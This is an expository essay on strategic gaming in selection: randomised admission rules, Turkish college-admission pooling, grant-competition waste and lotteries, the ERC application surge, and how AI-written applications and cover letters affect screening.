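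Randomness can help even an institution that cares only about accuracy. In one example, half the population are unqualified and have a score of 1, and the other half are qualified and have a score of 2, the maximum. Raising a score from 1 to 2 costs half of what acceptance is worth. Under any rule without randomness, the institution accepts everyone or no one, so half its decisions are wrong. If it instead accepts everyone with a 2 and a random half of those with a 1, nobody gains by gaming, and three quarters of its decisions are right.

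For a broad class of gaming costs, Braverman and Garg prove that some rule that nobody games is at least as efficient as any other rule. They start with a rule that people do game and reduce each person's chance of acceptance by the cost of the gaming they did to get it. Nobody then has a reason to game. For qualified people, the lower chance of acceptance is exactly offset by the gaming costs they save. Unqualified people are also less likely to get in, which makes the decisions more accurate.

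The professional body wants to certify everyone with a type of 0.8 or more. With 1,000 candidates and c = 10, a cut-off of 0.9 makes no mistakes, but qualified candidates together spend the value of 50 certificates on gaming. Under the replacement rule, the chance of getting a certificate rises from zero at 0.8 to certainty at 0.9. This rule wrongly rejects 50 qualified candidates on average, but nothing is wasted on gaming, so it is as efficient as the cut-off. Starting the rise at 0.75 and ending it at 0.85 halves the number of mistakes to 25.

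The proof gives a unit of effort the same weight as a wrong decision, and Braverman and Garg note that the theorem fails if effort has less weight. For the professional body, the cut-off of 0.9 beats every gaming-proof rule if wasting as much effort as a certificate is worth is less than half as bad as making a wrong decision.

### Can an institution stick to a draw?

Braverman and Garg prove that whenever a random rule is more accurate than the best fixed one, the institution could do even better by abandoning the random rule once it has the scores. The law may also prevent an institution from using a random rule if it requires the same decision for applicants with the same features.

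Competition between institutions makes a lottery less effective at deterring gaming. Suppose five universities all use the slope from 0.75 to 0.85, each holds its own draw, and students want only one place. A student at 0.75 has no chance anywhere. The student can raise the score to 0.76 by giving up a tenth of a place's value. This brings a 10% chance at each university and a 41% chance of getting in somewhere, so the slope no longer deters gaming. To deter it, the universities would have to agree on gentler slopes or hold a joint draw.

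Braverman and Garg suggest making the scores less precise. Suppose an exam board adds a random error of up to 0.05 in either direction to every result before sending it to the university, which then admits everyone with a reported score of at least 0.8. A student's chance of a place rises from 0 at a true score of 0.75 to 1 at 0.85, which is the gaming-proof slope for c = 10. The university has no reason to depart from its cut-off, because a higher reported score still indicates a better student on average. The random errors in effect act as a lottery, so the university doesn't have to hold one. But the board must keep the exact scores secret, and applicants may dislike the deliberate errors.

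In some of Braverman and Garg's examples, noise also makes decisions equally accurate for two groups that differ in how easily they can game, and it can make decisions more accurate overall at the same time.

### Turkish college admissions

Some university places are worth more than others, so students compete for a better college as well as for any place at all. In *Pareto Improvements in the Contest for College Admissions*, Krishna, Lychagin and colleagues (2025) study a system that assigns students to colleges in order of score, with the top scorers going to the best colleges. They ask whether every student could be at least as well off if everyone in some range of the ranking got the same score and a lottery divided among them the colleges they would have filled anyway. They judge this before the draw, so a student who draws a bad college may still regret the change.

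Pooling hurts the best students in the range, who lose their priority at the best colleges assigned to that range, but it also spares them the effort of competing for those colleges. Krishna and colleagues prove that if the student at the top of the range gains from pooling, everyone else in the range does too, and no student above the range is worse off.

For example, suppose that colleges are spread evenly in quality from 0 to 1, that students' abilities also range from 0 to 1, and that a student of ability x values a college of quality y at xy. A single lottery replaces the whole contest.

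| Share of students with ability below x | Best student's effort in the contest | Best student's payoff in the contest | Best student's payoff in the lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² (high ability common) | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| √x (low ability common) | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

The best student is better off with the lottery than with competing only if there are many strong rivals, because the contest is then so fierce that winning it is hardly worthwhile.

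To find out which case is closer to reality, Krishna and colleagues used data on Turkish applicants, who can retake the entrance exam every year. Only the last attempt counts, and students' decisions to retake the exam indicate how much they value a better place. Even students with nearly perfect scores often try again, which suggests that the value of a place rises sharply at the very top. The researchers estimated the cost of a higher score from which students chose private or selective schools and which took extra preparatory courses. From these estimates they worked out the distribution of ability and simulated the contest with and without pooling.

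The estimates suggest that giving the same score to about the lowest 52% of students would leave nobody worse off, however much better some colleges are than others. Given the estimated values of Turkish colleges, about the lowest 63% could share a score without making anyone worse off. The student at the top of that group would be just as well off as before. Students' average payoff would rise by 32%, and the average for those sharing a score would rise by 83%. Students above the group would compete as before.

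These gains come from a simulation, since Turkey hasn't tried the policy. The pooled students gain so much because they stop preparing altogether. Krishna and colleagues treat preparation as a cost, net of any direct benefit, which makes sense for drilling exam techniques. But their estimates include the cost of attending better schools, which probably teach students something useful. If so, a policy under which most students make no effort could do harm that the simulation leaves out.

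The model also assumes that all students rank colleges the same way and can choose their scores precisely. The researchers checked the second assumption by simulating the policy with random exam results and retakes, and students still gained, whatever their standing before high school. The researchers didn't relax the first assumption. Differences in taste might matter a lot, because a lottery could assign a student to a distant college when a nearby one would have suited them better.

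A laboratory experiment with 602 people tested the model's predictions. Participants chose how much to spend on "virtual study materials" to reach the threshold for a college. Pooling raised their total payoff by 18.9%, close to the predicted 20%. Low-ability participants gained over 70%, slightly more than predicted.

The high-ability group should have been unaffected but lost 1.7%. The loss came from participants just above the pooled range, some of whom chose the lottery even though a better college was worth the effort. Krishna and colleagues think these participants may have liked the lottery for its own sake. If Turkish applicants behaved the same way, up to 15% of them could be slightly worse off.

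The participants knew the thresholds and didn't have to guess what others would do. The experiment therefore supports the model's account of how individuals choose effort, but it can't show whether the estimated costs for Turkish students are right.

### What the case for a lottery depends on

People may disagree about lotteries because they disagree about whether the effort and money applicants put into raising their scores matter. An allocator that ignores these burdens has no reason to randomise unless a higher cut-off selects applicants badly, which can happen when scores have a maximum or only some applicants can game them.

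People may also disagree about what the effort achieves. *Non-Market Allocation Mechanisms* (Augias and Perez-Richet, 2023) studies applicants who can make a costly investment that really improves them. A random rule encourages them, especially the best ones, to invest, but the allocator still does best with a fixed pass mark. Someone who thinks exam preparation is mostly real learning should therefore be less keen on randomising than someone who thinks it is mostly test tricks.

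Yet a lottery can be better even when the goal is to encourage effort. *Optimal Large-Contest Design* (2026) considers a designer who wants to maximize total effort. If the designer can measure effort precisely, the cutoff for a prize may rise until many people don't bother to compete. Reducing the top scorers' chance of a prize makes the competition less intense, so more people take part. In this model, the case for a lottery gets stronger as measurement becomes more precise.

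A lottery saves effort only if applicants believe it is real. Some research funders already draw lots, and an applicant who suspected that the draw was a formality would polish the proposal just as much as before. Even mild doubt can lead to wasted effort. Suppose students think there is a one-in-five chance that the university will ignore its slope from 0.75 to 0.85 and admit everyone with a score of at least 0.8. With c = 10, every student between 0.74 and 0.8 would then gain by climbing to 0.8. Those 60 students would waste effort worth 18 places, even if the university had always intended to use the slope.

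## How much of the competition for research money is waste?

Competitions for research grants have most of the features of the models discussed so far. The reviewers who rank proposals also make mistakes, and applicants who lose get nothing for the time they spent. Grants are one of the few cases where somebody has measured how much time applicants put in.

### The time behind a grant

In a large survey of leading American universities, academics spent 8% of their working time, and 19% of their research time, preparing grant proposals (cited in Gross and Bergstrom, 2019, *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*). In a narrower survey of astronomers and psychologists who had applied to NASA, the National Institutes of Health or the National Science Foundation, lead researchers spent an average of 116 hours on an application (cited in Adda and Ottaviani,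 2024, *Grantmaking, Grading on a Curve, and the Paradox of Relative Evaluation*).

These hours add up when most applicants lose. The European Research Council (ERC), which funds basic research in the European Union, received 7,710 applications for its 2027 Starting Grants and can award up to 373 (Research POP, *ERC Starting Grant Applications Rise by 60%*, 2026). At 116 hours each, the applications would have taken about 890,000 hours, or more than 500 working years, which is 1.4 working years per grant. If an hour of a researcher's time is worth €60, the applications cost about €144,000 per grant, roughly a tenth of the €1.5 million that a Starting Grant normally provides.

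This is only a rough estimate. The 116 hours come from American researchers in a few fields, who applied before AI could draft a proposal. The figure covers only the lead researcher, but colleagues, university administrators and reviewers also spend time on each application. Some of the writing is useful, though, because explaining a project often improves it.

### Grants as a contest

Gross and Bergstrom model how much work researchers put into a proposal. A project's type, θ, is its scientific value. The researcher writes a proposal of strength x, which takes time away from research. In their main example, the science lost is worth x²/θ, so a strong proposal is easier to write for a good project than for a poor one. The researcher recovers a fraction k of this loss because writing sharpens ideas, and the rest is waste.

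A funded researcher gains θ, the value of the science, and may also gain a private reward v₀, such as a promotion. The researcher chooses x to maximise

(chance of a grant at strength x) · (θ + v₀) − (1 − k) · x²/θ

If reviewers rank proposals perfectly, the funded projects are simply those above some threshold θ\*. All the winners write proposals of the same strength, which is just high enough that a researcher at the threshold gains nothing by applying. That researcher wastes the full value of the grant, θ\* + v₀. A researcher with a better project wastes less, namely

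(θ\*/θ) · (θ\* + v₀)

The amount of wasted effort does not depend on the fraction k. If writing proposals becomes more useful, researchers write more of them, until the effort they don't get back is as large as before.

The table applies these formulas to the example, where θ runs from 0.25 to 1 and good projects are rarer than poor ones. Only the last column includes the private reward, set at 0.25.

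| Share of projects funded | Average value of a funded project | Waste per grant | Gain to science per grant | Gain with private rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 15% | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.18 | −0.04 |
| 5% | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.11 | −0.13 |
| 1% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | −0.19 |

When the funder supports fewer projects, it supports better ones, but waste grows faster than quality because the winners become more alike. With 45% funded, a very good project is far better than the best one that misses out, and this advantage saves its author a lot of work. With 1% funded, the best loser is almost as good as the winners, so the winners have to do work worth nearly as much as the grant. Gross and Bergstrom prove that the gain per grant vanishes as the share funded approaches zero, whatever the distribution of projects.

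Private rewards for winning a grant, such as promotion, add to the waste because they lead everyone to work harder on proposals without changing who wins. That extra work takes time away from research. In the example, a programme that funds 15% of projects would do more harm than good. The researchers who apply still gain, because the chance of promotion makes up for the research they give up.

Gross and Bergstrom's example uses illustrative numbers, not data. When 5% of proposals are funded, the waste in the example equals 88% of the value of the science, while the estimate from survey hours was about a tenth of the grant money. The two figures measure different things, since a grant pays for equipment and salaries and isn't worth €1.5 million to the person who receives it. The example also assumes perfect review, which exaggerates the waste. If reviewers can't reliably tell a very good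 proposal from an excellent one, the last weeks of polishing bring little benefit, so the best researchers stop earlier. A competition with noisy review can therefore still benefit science even when it makes only one award.

### Why shorter forms don't save time

Funders have tried to save researchers' time by asking applicants to write less. In 2012 two divisions of the NSF replaced two competitions a year with one that had a short first stage. Gross and Bergstrom report that the total workload hardly fell, and the NSF later dropped the two-stage system. In 2014 Australia's medical research council halved the length of its applications. Researchers then spent more time on their proposals, both individually and in total.

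The contest model predicts that a new format won't reduce effort, because effort depends on the value and number of grants. A shorter form makes a given standard easier to reach, so the standard rises, as the university's cut-off did when points became easier to gain. The two results are anecdotal, as Gross and Bergstrom say, and Australian researchers may have needed time to get used to the new form. But both are hard to explain if people simply write until they have filled the pages.

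### A lottery among good proposals

The model also covers partial lotteries, in which reviewers select the proposals good enough to fund and the funder draws the winners from these. Suppose 1,000 researchers have projects and the funder has 50 grants. It could fund the best 50 projects or enter the best 450 in a draw. Each project in the draw has a one-in-nine chance of a grant, so getting in is worth a ninth as much as a grant, and researchers put in a ninth of the effort they would make if all 450 got grants.

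Gross and Bergstrom prove that the value and waste per grant depend only on how many projects get into the draw, not on how many win. Funding 5% of projects by a draw among the best 45% therefore has the same results per grant as funding all of the best 45%. Compared with funding the best 5% without a draw, this lowers the average value of a funded project from 0.89 to 0.66, but it also lowers the waste from 0.78 to 0.38, so the gain to science rises from 0.11 to 0.28.

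A draw with several tiers, in which better proposals get better odds, falls in between. It selects better projects than a single draw but wastes more effort.

In this example, the funder would do best to draw 50 of the 1,000 names at random and ask nobody to write a proposal. The average funded project would be worth 0.50 and the waste would be zero. The hazard rate of project values rises throughout, and in simpler models a plain lottery beat a contest under that condition. But the example assumes that even the worst project is worth 0.25 and that nobody else can enter. A real draw for €1.5 million that required no proposal would attract many people with no project.

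### How noise attracts applicants

Gross and Bergstrom treat the number of possible applicants as fixed and let each choose how hard to work. Adda and Ottaviani do the reverse. In their model every application takes the same effort, and researchers decide only whether to apply. Each knows the merit of their own project, and reviewers see the merit plus an error. A researcher applies if

(chance of a grant) · (value of a grant) ≥ cost of applying

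Suppose 1,000 researchers have types spread evenly from 0 to 1, a funder has 200 grants, and applying costs a fifth of what a grant is worth to the applicant. The researcher who is only just willing to apply then has a 20% chance of winning a grant. The table assumes that reviewers' errors are spread evenly over a range of a given width.

| Width of reviewers' errors | Applicants | Success rate | Total cost of applying, in grants |
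|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 100% | 40 |
| 0.4 | 328 | 61% | 66 |
| 1 | 463 | 43% | 93 |
| 2 | 580 | 34% | 116 |
| Pure lottery | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |

If review is perfect, researchers outside the top 200 know they will lose and don't apply. As review gets noisier, weaker researchers have a chance, so they apply too. A pure lottery attracts everybody, and the applications together cost as much as all the grants are worth.

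This is the opposite of Gross and Bergstrom's conclusion about lotteries, because the two models hold different things fixed. A lottery reduces how hard each applicant works but increases the number who find it worth applying, so it saves time overall only if the first effect is larger. If a funder halves the time that an application takes and twice as many people apply, applicants save no time in total and reviewers have twice as many applications to read.

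### When budgets follow applications

Noise matters more when a field's budget depends on how many people apply. The ERC, the NIH and the main Canadian funders divide money between fields in proportion to the number of applications each field receives or the amount its applicants request, so every field has about the same success rate.

Adda and Ottaviani show that this rule can leave a field with no applicants when review is accurate. Suppose that a field with 1,000 researchers always funds a fifth of its applicants, and everyone knows their own rank. Only the top 200 can win, so the other 800 don't apply. With 200 applicants the field gets only 40 grants, so another 160 researchers drop out. The next round has 40 applicants and 8 grants, and this continues until nobody applies, not even the best researcher. Adda and Ottaviani call this the paradox of relative evaluation. Real fields don't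 collapse like this because review is noisy enough that weaker researchers still hope to win.

When two fields compete for money, the one with noisier evaluation attracts more applicants and takes budget from the one with more accurate evaluation. Each field therefore has a reason to keep its evaluation noisy, although this lowers the quality of what it funds.

Adda and Ottaviani tested the prediction on a 2014 reform at the ERC. Before the reform, fixed shares of the budget went to three broad domains: about 39% to the life sciences, 44% to the physical sciences and engineering, and 17% to the social sciences and humanities. Panels competed for money only within their own domain. The reform made all panels compete for the whole budget. Funding for the social sciences and humanities then rose by 60%, and funding for the life sciences fell by 20%.

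The ERC doesn't publish individual reviewers' grades, so Adda and Ottaviani measured noise with 40,156 grades of 9,964 applications to the Research Council of Norway. They used a text classifier to match each application to one of 25 ERC panels, then calculated how often reviewers in each panel's field agreed. Agreement was high in mathematics and low in history and cultural studies. The reform changed each panel's competitors, and so how noisy its evaluation was relative to theirs. When a panel's noise was one standard deviation higher, its number of applications and its share of the budget were about 0.4 standard deviations higher.

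The evidence fits the theory, but it comes from a single reform and from reviewers at another funder. Much of the difference in noise separates the social sciences and humanities from other fields, so anything else that made those fields grow after 2014 could look like an effect of noise. This is less likely to be the whole explanation because, within the social sciences and humanities, history and cultural studies gained budget share while economics and management stayed about level.

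The ERC still sets each panel's budget in proportion to the money its applicants request, as it explains in the statistics for its 2026 Starting Grants (ERC, 2026).

### How far reviewers agree

Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (*Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, 2026) obtained reviewers' scores for 2,267 British grant applications from four open calls in 2023, two in the social sciences and two in engineering and the physical sciences. On average, the scores of two reviewers of the same proposal had a correlation of 0.24, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none.

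After the first reviews, the funder drops low-scoring proposals and panellists score the rest. Their scores had a correlation of 0.38. Thelwall and colleagues note that panellists see many proposals and so may use the scale more consistently. But panellists also read the same reviews before scoring, which would bring their scores closer together even if they judged no more accurately.

Averaging over several reviewers removes some of the noise. If two reviewers have a correlation of r, the averages of two separate groups of n reviewers should have a correlation of

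n·r / (1 + (n − 1)·r)

For n = 3 and r = 0.24, this is 0.49. The next table shows how many winners two such groups would share if scores followed a bell curve and each group funded its own top scorers.

| Reviewers per proposal | Correlation between the groups | Same winners, 20% funded | Same winners, 5% funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.49 | 43% | 24% |
| 10 | 0.76 | 61% | 45% |
| Pure lottery | 0 | 20% | 5% |

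When three reviewers read each proposal and 5% of proposals are funded, about three quarters of the winners would be different if other reviewers had read the proposals. Those other reviewers would still pick the same winners almost five times as often as random selection would. More reviewers would help, but giving each European Research Council application ten reviews would take 77,100 reviews in total.

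How much reviewers agree doesn't show how accurate they are. They might agree because they share a prejudice, or disagree because one is an expert on the method and another on the subject. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) argues that disagreement is often systematic, because reviewers look for different qualities. If so, a funder choosing reviewers is partly choosing which qualities to reward, and better training wouldn't make the reviewers' scores agree.

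### The rise in European applications

The ERC received 7,710 applications for its 2027 Starting Grants, 60% more than the 4,807 in the previous round. According to Research POP's summary of a report in *Nature*, the success rate should be about 4.8%, compared with 8.8% for the 2026 call. Daily Baltic's *ERC starter grant success rate set to fall below 5%* (2026) reports that the budget also fell, from €705 million to €594 million. The number of grants fell from 421 to 373. Most of the drop in the success rate comes from the extra applications, which would have lowered it to 5.5% even if the number of grants had stayed the same. The cut in grants alone would have lowered it to 7.8%.

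The increase in applications may be due to wider eligibility rather than AI. Maria Leptin, the ERC's president, said that language models can help applicants write and format proposals much faster, but the ERC also changed its eligibility rules in the same round. BayFOR's *ERC Work Programme 2027* explains that researchers could previously apply from two to seven years after their doctorate, and can now apply at any time up to ten years after it. This doubled the eligibility period from five years to ten. If researchers in the added years applied as often as everyone else, the change alone would have raised applications by 100%, more than the whole increase.

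Researchers who became eligible under the new rules probably apply less often than those who already were. New doctors have had little time to develop a project, and people more than seven years past their doctorate could already apply for the next grant up, the Consolidator Grant. More applications are also coming from outside the EU. The ERC could settle much of this by publishing how many of the 7,710 applicants would have been eligible under the old rules.

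Applications were already rising before the rules changed. Starting Grant applications grew by 13% and then 22% in the two previous rounds, according to The Brussels Times' *EU research grant applications surge 60% amid €594m funding limit* (2026). Applications for Advanced Grants, which go to established researchers, rose by 37% between 2024 and 2026. The ERC (2026) reports a rise of only 3.9% in the latest year, so nearly all of that increase came the year before.

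Other European funders have seen similar growth. Naddaf (2025) reported in Nature that the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie postdoctoral fellowships received more than 17,000 applications in 2025, almost 65% more than in 2024, and that applications for the early-career grants of Germany's main research funder were up by 20%. Growth at so many funders at once suggests a common cause. AI may have made applications easier to write, or a shortage of academic jobs or of research money elsewhere may be pushing people to apply more widely.

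A success rate below 5% is not new either. The first Starting Grant call rejected 97% of applicants, as Fleck complained at the time in *Grant contest proves an ill-conceived lottery*, although Daily Baltic describes the current rate as the lowest since the programme began in 2007. More than 8,600 young researchers wrote substantial proposals for that first call and got no grant, long before language models were available to help with applications.

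If each application took as long as before, the total time spent on applications per grant would have risen by about 80% since the previous round. Each application would have to take 45% less time to keep that total unchanged.

### Language models in American proposals

Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*, studied what happens when researchers use large language models to apply for federal grants. Two large American universities gave them about 1,600 NSF proposals and 4,100 NIH proposals from 2021 to 2025, including ones that failed. They also used the public summaries of about 131,000 awards from the two agencies.

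To detect AI writing, they compared how often words appear in summaries from 2021 with how often the same words appear when a language model rewrites those summaries. From this they estimated what share of the sentences in each later summary a model had written or changed. The share rose sharply from 2023. Most researchers had either almost no AI text in their summaries or about 10% to 15%.

Qian and colleagues then compared proposals by the same researcher. Proposals with a lot of AI text (at the 75th percentile) differed from those with little (at the 25th) in three ways:

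- Their content was closer to what the agency had funded the year before. Among awards, they ranked about 5 percentile points lower in distinctiveness at the NSF and 4 points lower at the NIH.
- Their chance of success was about 4 percentage points higher at the NIH. There was no clear difference at the NSF.
- Once funded, they led to about 5% more publications at the NIH but no clear increase in highly cited ones. Again there was no clear difference at the NSF.

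When Qian and colleagues had a model rewrite old summaries, the distinctiveness score hardly changed, so the loss of distinctiveness doesn't seem to be a matter of style. But this doesn't prove that AI makes research more conventional, because researchers may write their adventurous proposals themselves and have AI write the routine ones. Comparing proposals by the same person can't rule that out.

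The NIH result may have arisen because reviewers there prefer clear, familiar proposals, and the projects behind such proposals reliably produce ordinary papers. It could also mean that AI polish misleads reviewers, but that seems less likely. If polish mostly helped weak projects win, we would expect the funded projects to produce less, and they produced slightly more. Publication counts from the first year or two can't show whether the NIH missed something more original.

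Uniform writing also makes selection harder. *When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery* examines the Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships, where a proposal must score at least 70% to count as good enough to fund. This threshold used to rule out about 20% of proposals and now rules out only about 5%. The change coincided with the spread of language models, but that doesn't show they caused it, and some proposals may really have become better.

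### Draws before and after review

This matters for partial lotteries, because they rely on reviewers to keep weak projects out of the draw. If nearly every proposal passes review, the draw is close to a lottery among all applicants. To keep weak projects out, the funder would have to set a higher passing mark, and researchers would again compete to reach it.

Several funders use partial lotteries. Gross and Bergstrom mention two in New Zealand and Germany's Volkswagen Foundation, which adopted them for riskier research. Equality by Lot (2022) reported that in Britain, the British Academy and the Natural Environment Research Council had decided to award some grants by lot. They wanted to reduce the advantage of famous names and institutions, which a lottery can do even if it saves no time.

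A funder can also hold the draw before peer review. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* studies a German funding line that did this, and links the change to more women and a lower estimated economic cost. The link may not be causal, but there is good reason to expect savings. Suppose the ERC asked all 7,710 applicants for a sketch that took 8 hours, drew 1,000 at random and invited only these to write full proposals. Applicants would spend about 178,000 hours instead of 890,000. Even if twice as many people sent in sketches, the total would be about 239,000 hours, because there would still be 1,000 full proposals.

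The drawback is that most of the best projects would drop out before anyone had read them. Reviewers would then fund 373 of the 1,000, a much easier choice than picking one in twenty. How much quality the funder loses depends on how well reviewers could have identified the very best projects. With a correlation of 0.24 between reviewers, the loss is real but smaller than it looks.

### Limits on applications

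*Peer Review, Program Officers and Science Funding* describes scientists' choice of how many proposals to write as a prisoner's dilemma. Each scientist can improve their own chances by submitting more, but if everyone does, nobody's chances improve and everyone has more to write and review. If each scientist submits two proposals and the funder supports 10% of them, a limit of one each would raise the success rate to 20% and halve the writing. Scientists would presumably submit their better idea, so the funder would lose little.

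The ERC already has strict limits per applicant. Under its 2027 rules, a person may normally submit only one proposal and can't win more than one Starting Grant in a career, according to the University of South Bohemia's *The ERC has published the 2027 Work Programme*. Applications still rose by 60%. A limit per person stops people from sending many proposals, but it doesn't limit how many people apply or how much effort each puts into the one proposal allowed.

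The contest model suggests reducing the private rewards instead. Gross and Bergstrom point out that American universities receive extra money for overheads with each grant, which gives administrators a reason to push staff to apply. Funders could pay overheads separately, for example based on the institution's recent research. They could also reward completed research instead of plans, so that the effort to win produces science. This would favour people who already have money and good equipment, and a measure of past success would invite gaming too.

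### Sorting by machine

AI can also help reviewers with the extra applications. The Spanish funder La Caixa uses language models to identify proposals that are unlikely to succeed, and people quickly check these before rejecting them. Thelwall and colleagues tested such a filter on the 2,267 British applications. They had to use fairly small models on a secure computer and could give them only two sections of each application.

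The best of the six models, Gemma 3 27B, had a correlation of 0.26 with the average of the reviewers' scores. Its average correlation with individual reviewers was 0.19, compared with 0.24 between reviewers. It did worse at predicting panellists' scores, with a correlation of 0.14, compared with 0.38 between panellists. Thelwall and colleagues conclude that a model could help remove the weakest proposals or replace one reviewer, but could not replace the final panel. Larger models given the full application might do better.

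A correlation of 0.26 is strong enough only for a cautious filter. If the ERC let such a model reject the lowest-scoring fifth of applications, reviewers would have about 1,500 fewer to assess. Assuming scores follow a bell curve, the model would also reject about 8% of the proposals that reviewers would have placed in their top 5%, or roughly 30 of the 373 winners. Human checks could recover some of these, but would take up some of the reviewing time saved.

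The British applicants in 2023 were writing for human readers. If they had known that a model would read their proposals first, they could have run their drafts through a similar model and revised them until the score rose. Even a perfect filter would save only reviewers' time, because the applicants it rejected would already have written their proposals.

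## What happens when gaming becomes almost free?

Writing tools have made it almost effortless to produce a well-tailored job application. Since April 2023, many workers on Freelancer.com, a website where employers hire people for short online jobs, have been able to produce a cover letter for any job with a single click. The letter doesn't make them any better at the work, so producing it counts as gaming in the sense used here. The effect on who gets hired depends on whether the effort required has fallen equally for everyone or much further for some people than for others.

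### Cheaper for everyone, or only for some

In a simple example, a group of applicants have work histories that look equally good. They differ in *latent quality*, the part of their quality that the history doesn't reveal, and this is spread evenly from 0 to 10. The employer wants the best fifth of them and asks for a written report. For an applicant with latent quality θ and gaming ability g, scoring x takes effort of ((x − θ)/g)², measured as a fraction of what the job is worth to them. Nobody will add more than g points, so an employer who uses a cut-off score selects the people with the highest θ + g.

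| Range of gaming ability | Average latent quality of recruits | Average share of the job's value spent on gaming |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 9.0 | 25% |
| 100 to 101 | 9.0 | 98% |
| 1 to 11 | 7.9 | 62% |
| 1 to 101 | 5.4 | 80% |

If everyone's gaming ability rises by 99 points, the employer still hires almost exactly the right people, but those people now spend nearly as much to get the job as it is worth to them. If gaming ability instead varies from 1 to 101, the recruits are hardly better than people drawn at random, who would average 5.

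The table assumes that scores have no maximum, but a cover letter can do no more than address everything in the job advertisement. Once everybody can do that, all the letters look alike. *Performance Manipulation* (2026) models this case. When AI is good enough at a task, performing well is no longer easier for better workers than for weaker ones, so everyone sends the same signal. The paper recommends tests that reward creative work more than routine work, which AI can more easily do for people. AI may also help people learn faster, so in the model the signal disappears for good only if AI improves faster than it improves people's own skills.

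Chatbots may also even out applicants' knowledge of what an employer is looking for. *How Strategic Agents Respond* (Xie, Rauch and Zhang, 2025) simulated five settings, including hiring, each with 1,000 people who followed a language model's advice on where to put their effort. The models had no access to the decision rule, but on average their advice raised scores about as much as the standard theory of strategic classification predicts. Real applicants may not follow a chatbot's advice as exactly as the simulated people did.

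### Why no rule gets around a wide spread

Qian and Yu study what an employer should do as gaming abilities spread out. The employer sees each applicant's record, such as qualifications and work history, and asks for a report about latent quality. The employer has a fixed number of jobs and announces the chance of getting one for each combination of record and report. Qian and Yu judge these allocation rules by the value of the recruits minus what applicants spend on gaming. They assume that among people with the same record, gaming ability is unrelated to latent quality.

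Frankel and Kartik had already found that the best weight on a score falls towards zero as gaming ability varies more, but only for linear rules. Qian and Yu show that when gaming ability varies widely enough, setting a very high bar or using a lottery whose odds improve with the score doesn't help.

Their argument starts from two applicants. Suppose Ann and Ben have the same record, and Ann has one more point of latent quality. Her gaming ability is 10 and his is 20. Using the same cost formula as before, they would pay:

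| Score required, in points above Ann's latent quality | Cost to Ann | Cost to Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0025 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.30 |

A low bar favours Ann, but only slightly, so Ben will clear it too unless doing so improves his chances by almost nothing. A high bar favours Ben. At the point where the cost is the same for both, it is 0.01, so under any rule Ann's chance of a job can be at most one percentage point better than Ben's. With this cost formula, the limit is always the square of the gap in latent quality divided by the gap in gaming ability.

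When gaming abilities range over hundreds of points, a difference of ten hardly changes someone's place in that range. Almost every group of good candidates then has a counterpart that is slightly weaker, slightly better at gaming and nearly as likely to get a job. Averaged over all levels of gaming ability, good and weak candidates with the same record have nearly the same chances.

The employer might as well choose by record alone, which costs applicants nothing. Qian and Yu call this *strategic feature collapse*. They prove that as the spread grows without limit, under every rule that comes close to the best possible welfare, the employer hires almost the same people as it would by record alone, and applicants spend almost nothing on gaming. A general fall in the cost of gaming neither causes this collapse on its own nor prevents it when the spread grows.

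The result doesn't establish how wide the spread has to be. Qian and Yu show that the value of reports can vanish arbitrarily slowly, depending on how gaming ability is distributed. An employer facing a moderate spread may still learn a lot from reports.

### A second way in

Qian and Yu propose a two-track rule to keep what value the reports have. The employer hires applicants with very good records directly, without asking for a report. Some applicants whose records are too weak for this can still get a job if they reach a very high score. To make room for them, the employer slightly raises the standard for direct hiring.

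The second track works because there is a limit to how far anyone will raise their score. If nobody with a given record has a gaming ability above 20, an applicant with a latent quality of 0.6 will never score above 20.6. A cutoff of 20.6 therefore excludes everyone with a latent quality below 0.6, however good they are at gaming. To reach it, an applicant needs both high latent quality and a gaming ability close to 20. Few people have both, but those who do are better recruits than the people they displace from the bottom of the direct track.

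In one of Qian and Yu's examples, the employer hires half the applicants. The record adds between 0 and 1 to a recruit's value and latent quality adds between 0 and 4, so latent quality matters much more. The table shows the case where gaming ability ranges from 10 to 20 among people with weak records.

| Way of choosing | Value per applicant, after gaming costs |
|---|---|
| At random | 1.25 |
| By record alone | 1.375 |
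| Two tracks | about 1.376 |
| If the employer could see both qualities | 1.76 |

Qian and Yu prove that when the spread is wide, and under some further conditions, no other rule does noticeably better than two tracks. But here the second track recovers only about 0.001 of the 0.385 that the employer loses by not seeing latent quality.

Setting the bar also takes great precision. In this example latent quality, before the employer values it, runs only from 0 to 1. If the employer believed the highest gaming ability was 20 when it was really 21, the best gamers would get the job whatever their quality. If gaming ability had no upper limit, no bar would be safe, and using the record alone would work about as well as anything else. The more useful lesson is that an employer gains nothing by demanding a letter from people whose records would get them the job anyway.

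### Letters that change nothing

An employer may still demand those letters. Suppose gaming ability is at least 100 and averages about 102, and latent quality again runs from 0 to 1. The employer chooses recruits by their records alone but still requires each of them to score 100. Everyone it picks can reach 100 for less than the job is worth, so they all do, and they spend about 95% of the job's value on it. The employer gets the same recruits as it would without the requirement.

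Qian and Yu prove that this spending can approach the full value of all the jobs, even under a rule that is exactly optimal for the employer. This can happen when gaming becomes easier for everyone faster than the differences between people grow. In the model, the employer has no reason to drop the requirement, because it ignores what applicants spend and can read reports for free. Real employers have to read the reports or pay for software that does, which gives them some reason to stop asking for them.

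Waste on this scale also requires a score that people can keep raising with more effort. On Freelancer.com, workers who wrote letters with the site's AI tool submitted over three quarters of them within a minute of clicking the button. Such a letter, like a false address in Denmark, takes almost no effort and leaves little room to add more, so gaming there is more likely to do damage by changing who gets hired than by wasting effort.

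### Is a good gamer a good recruit?

Qian and Yu's conclusion depends on gaming ability being unrelated to latent quality. They give the example of surgeons with similar qualifications and experience, whose skill at polishing a résumé with AI need not be related to their skill at operating.

This is less convincing for a copywriter or a programmer, because getting good work out of a language model may now be part of the job. If gaming ability and quality are positively correlated, a high score can remain evidence of quality no matter how much gaming ability varies, as in the linear scholarship model.

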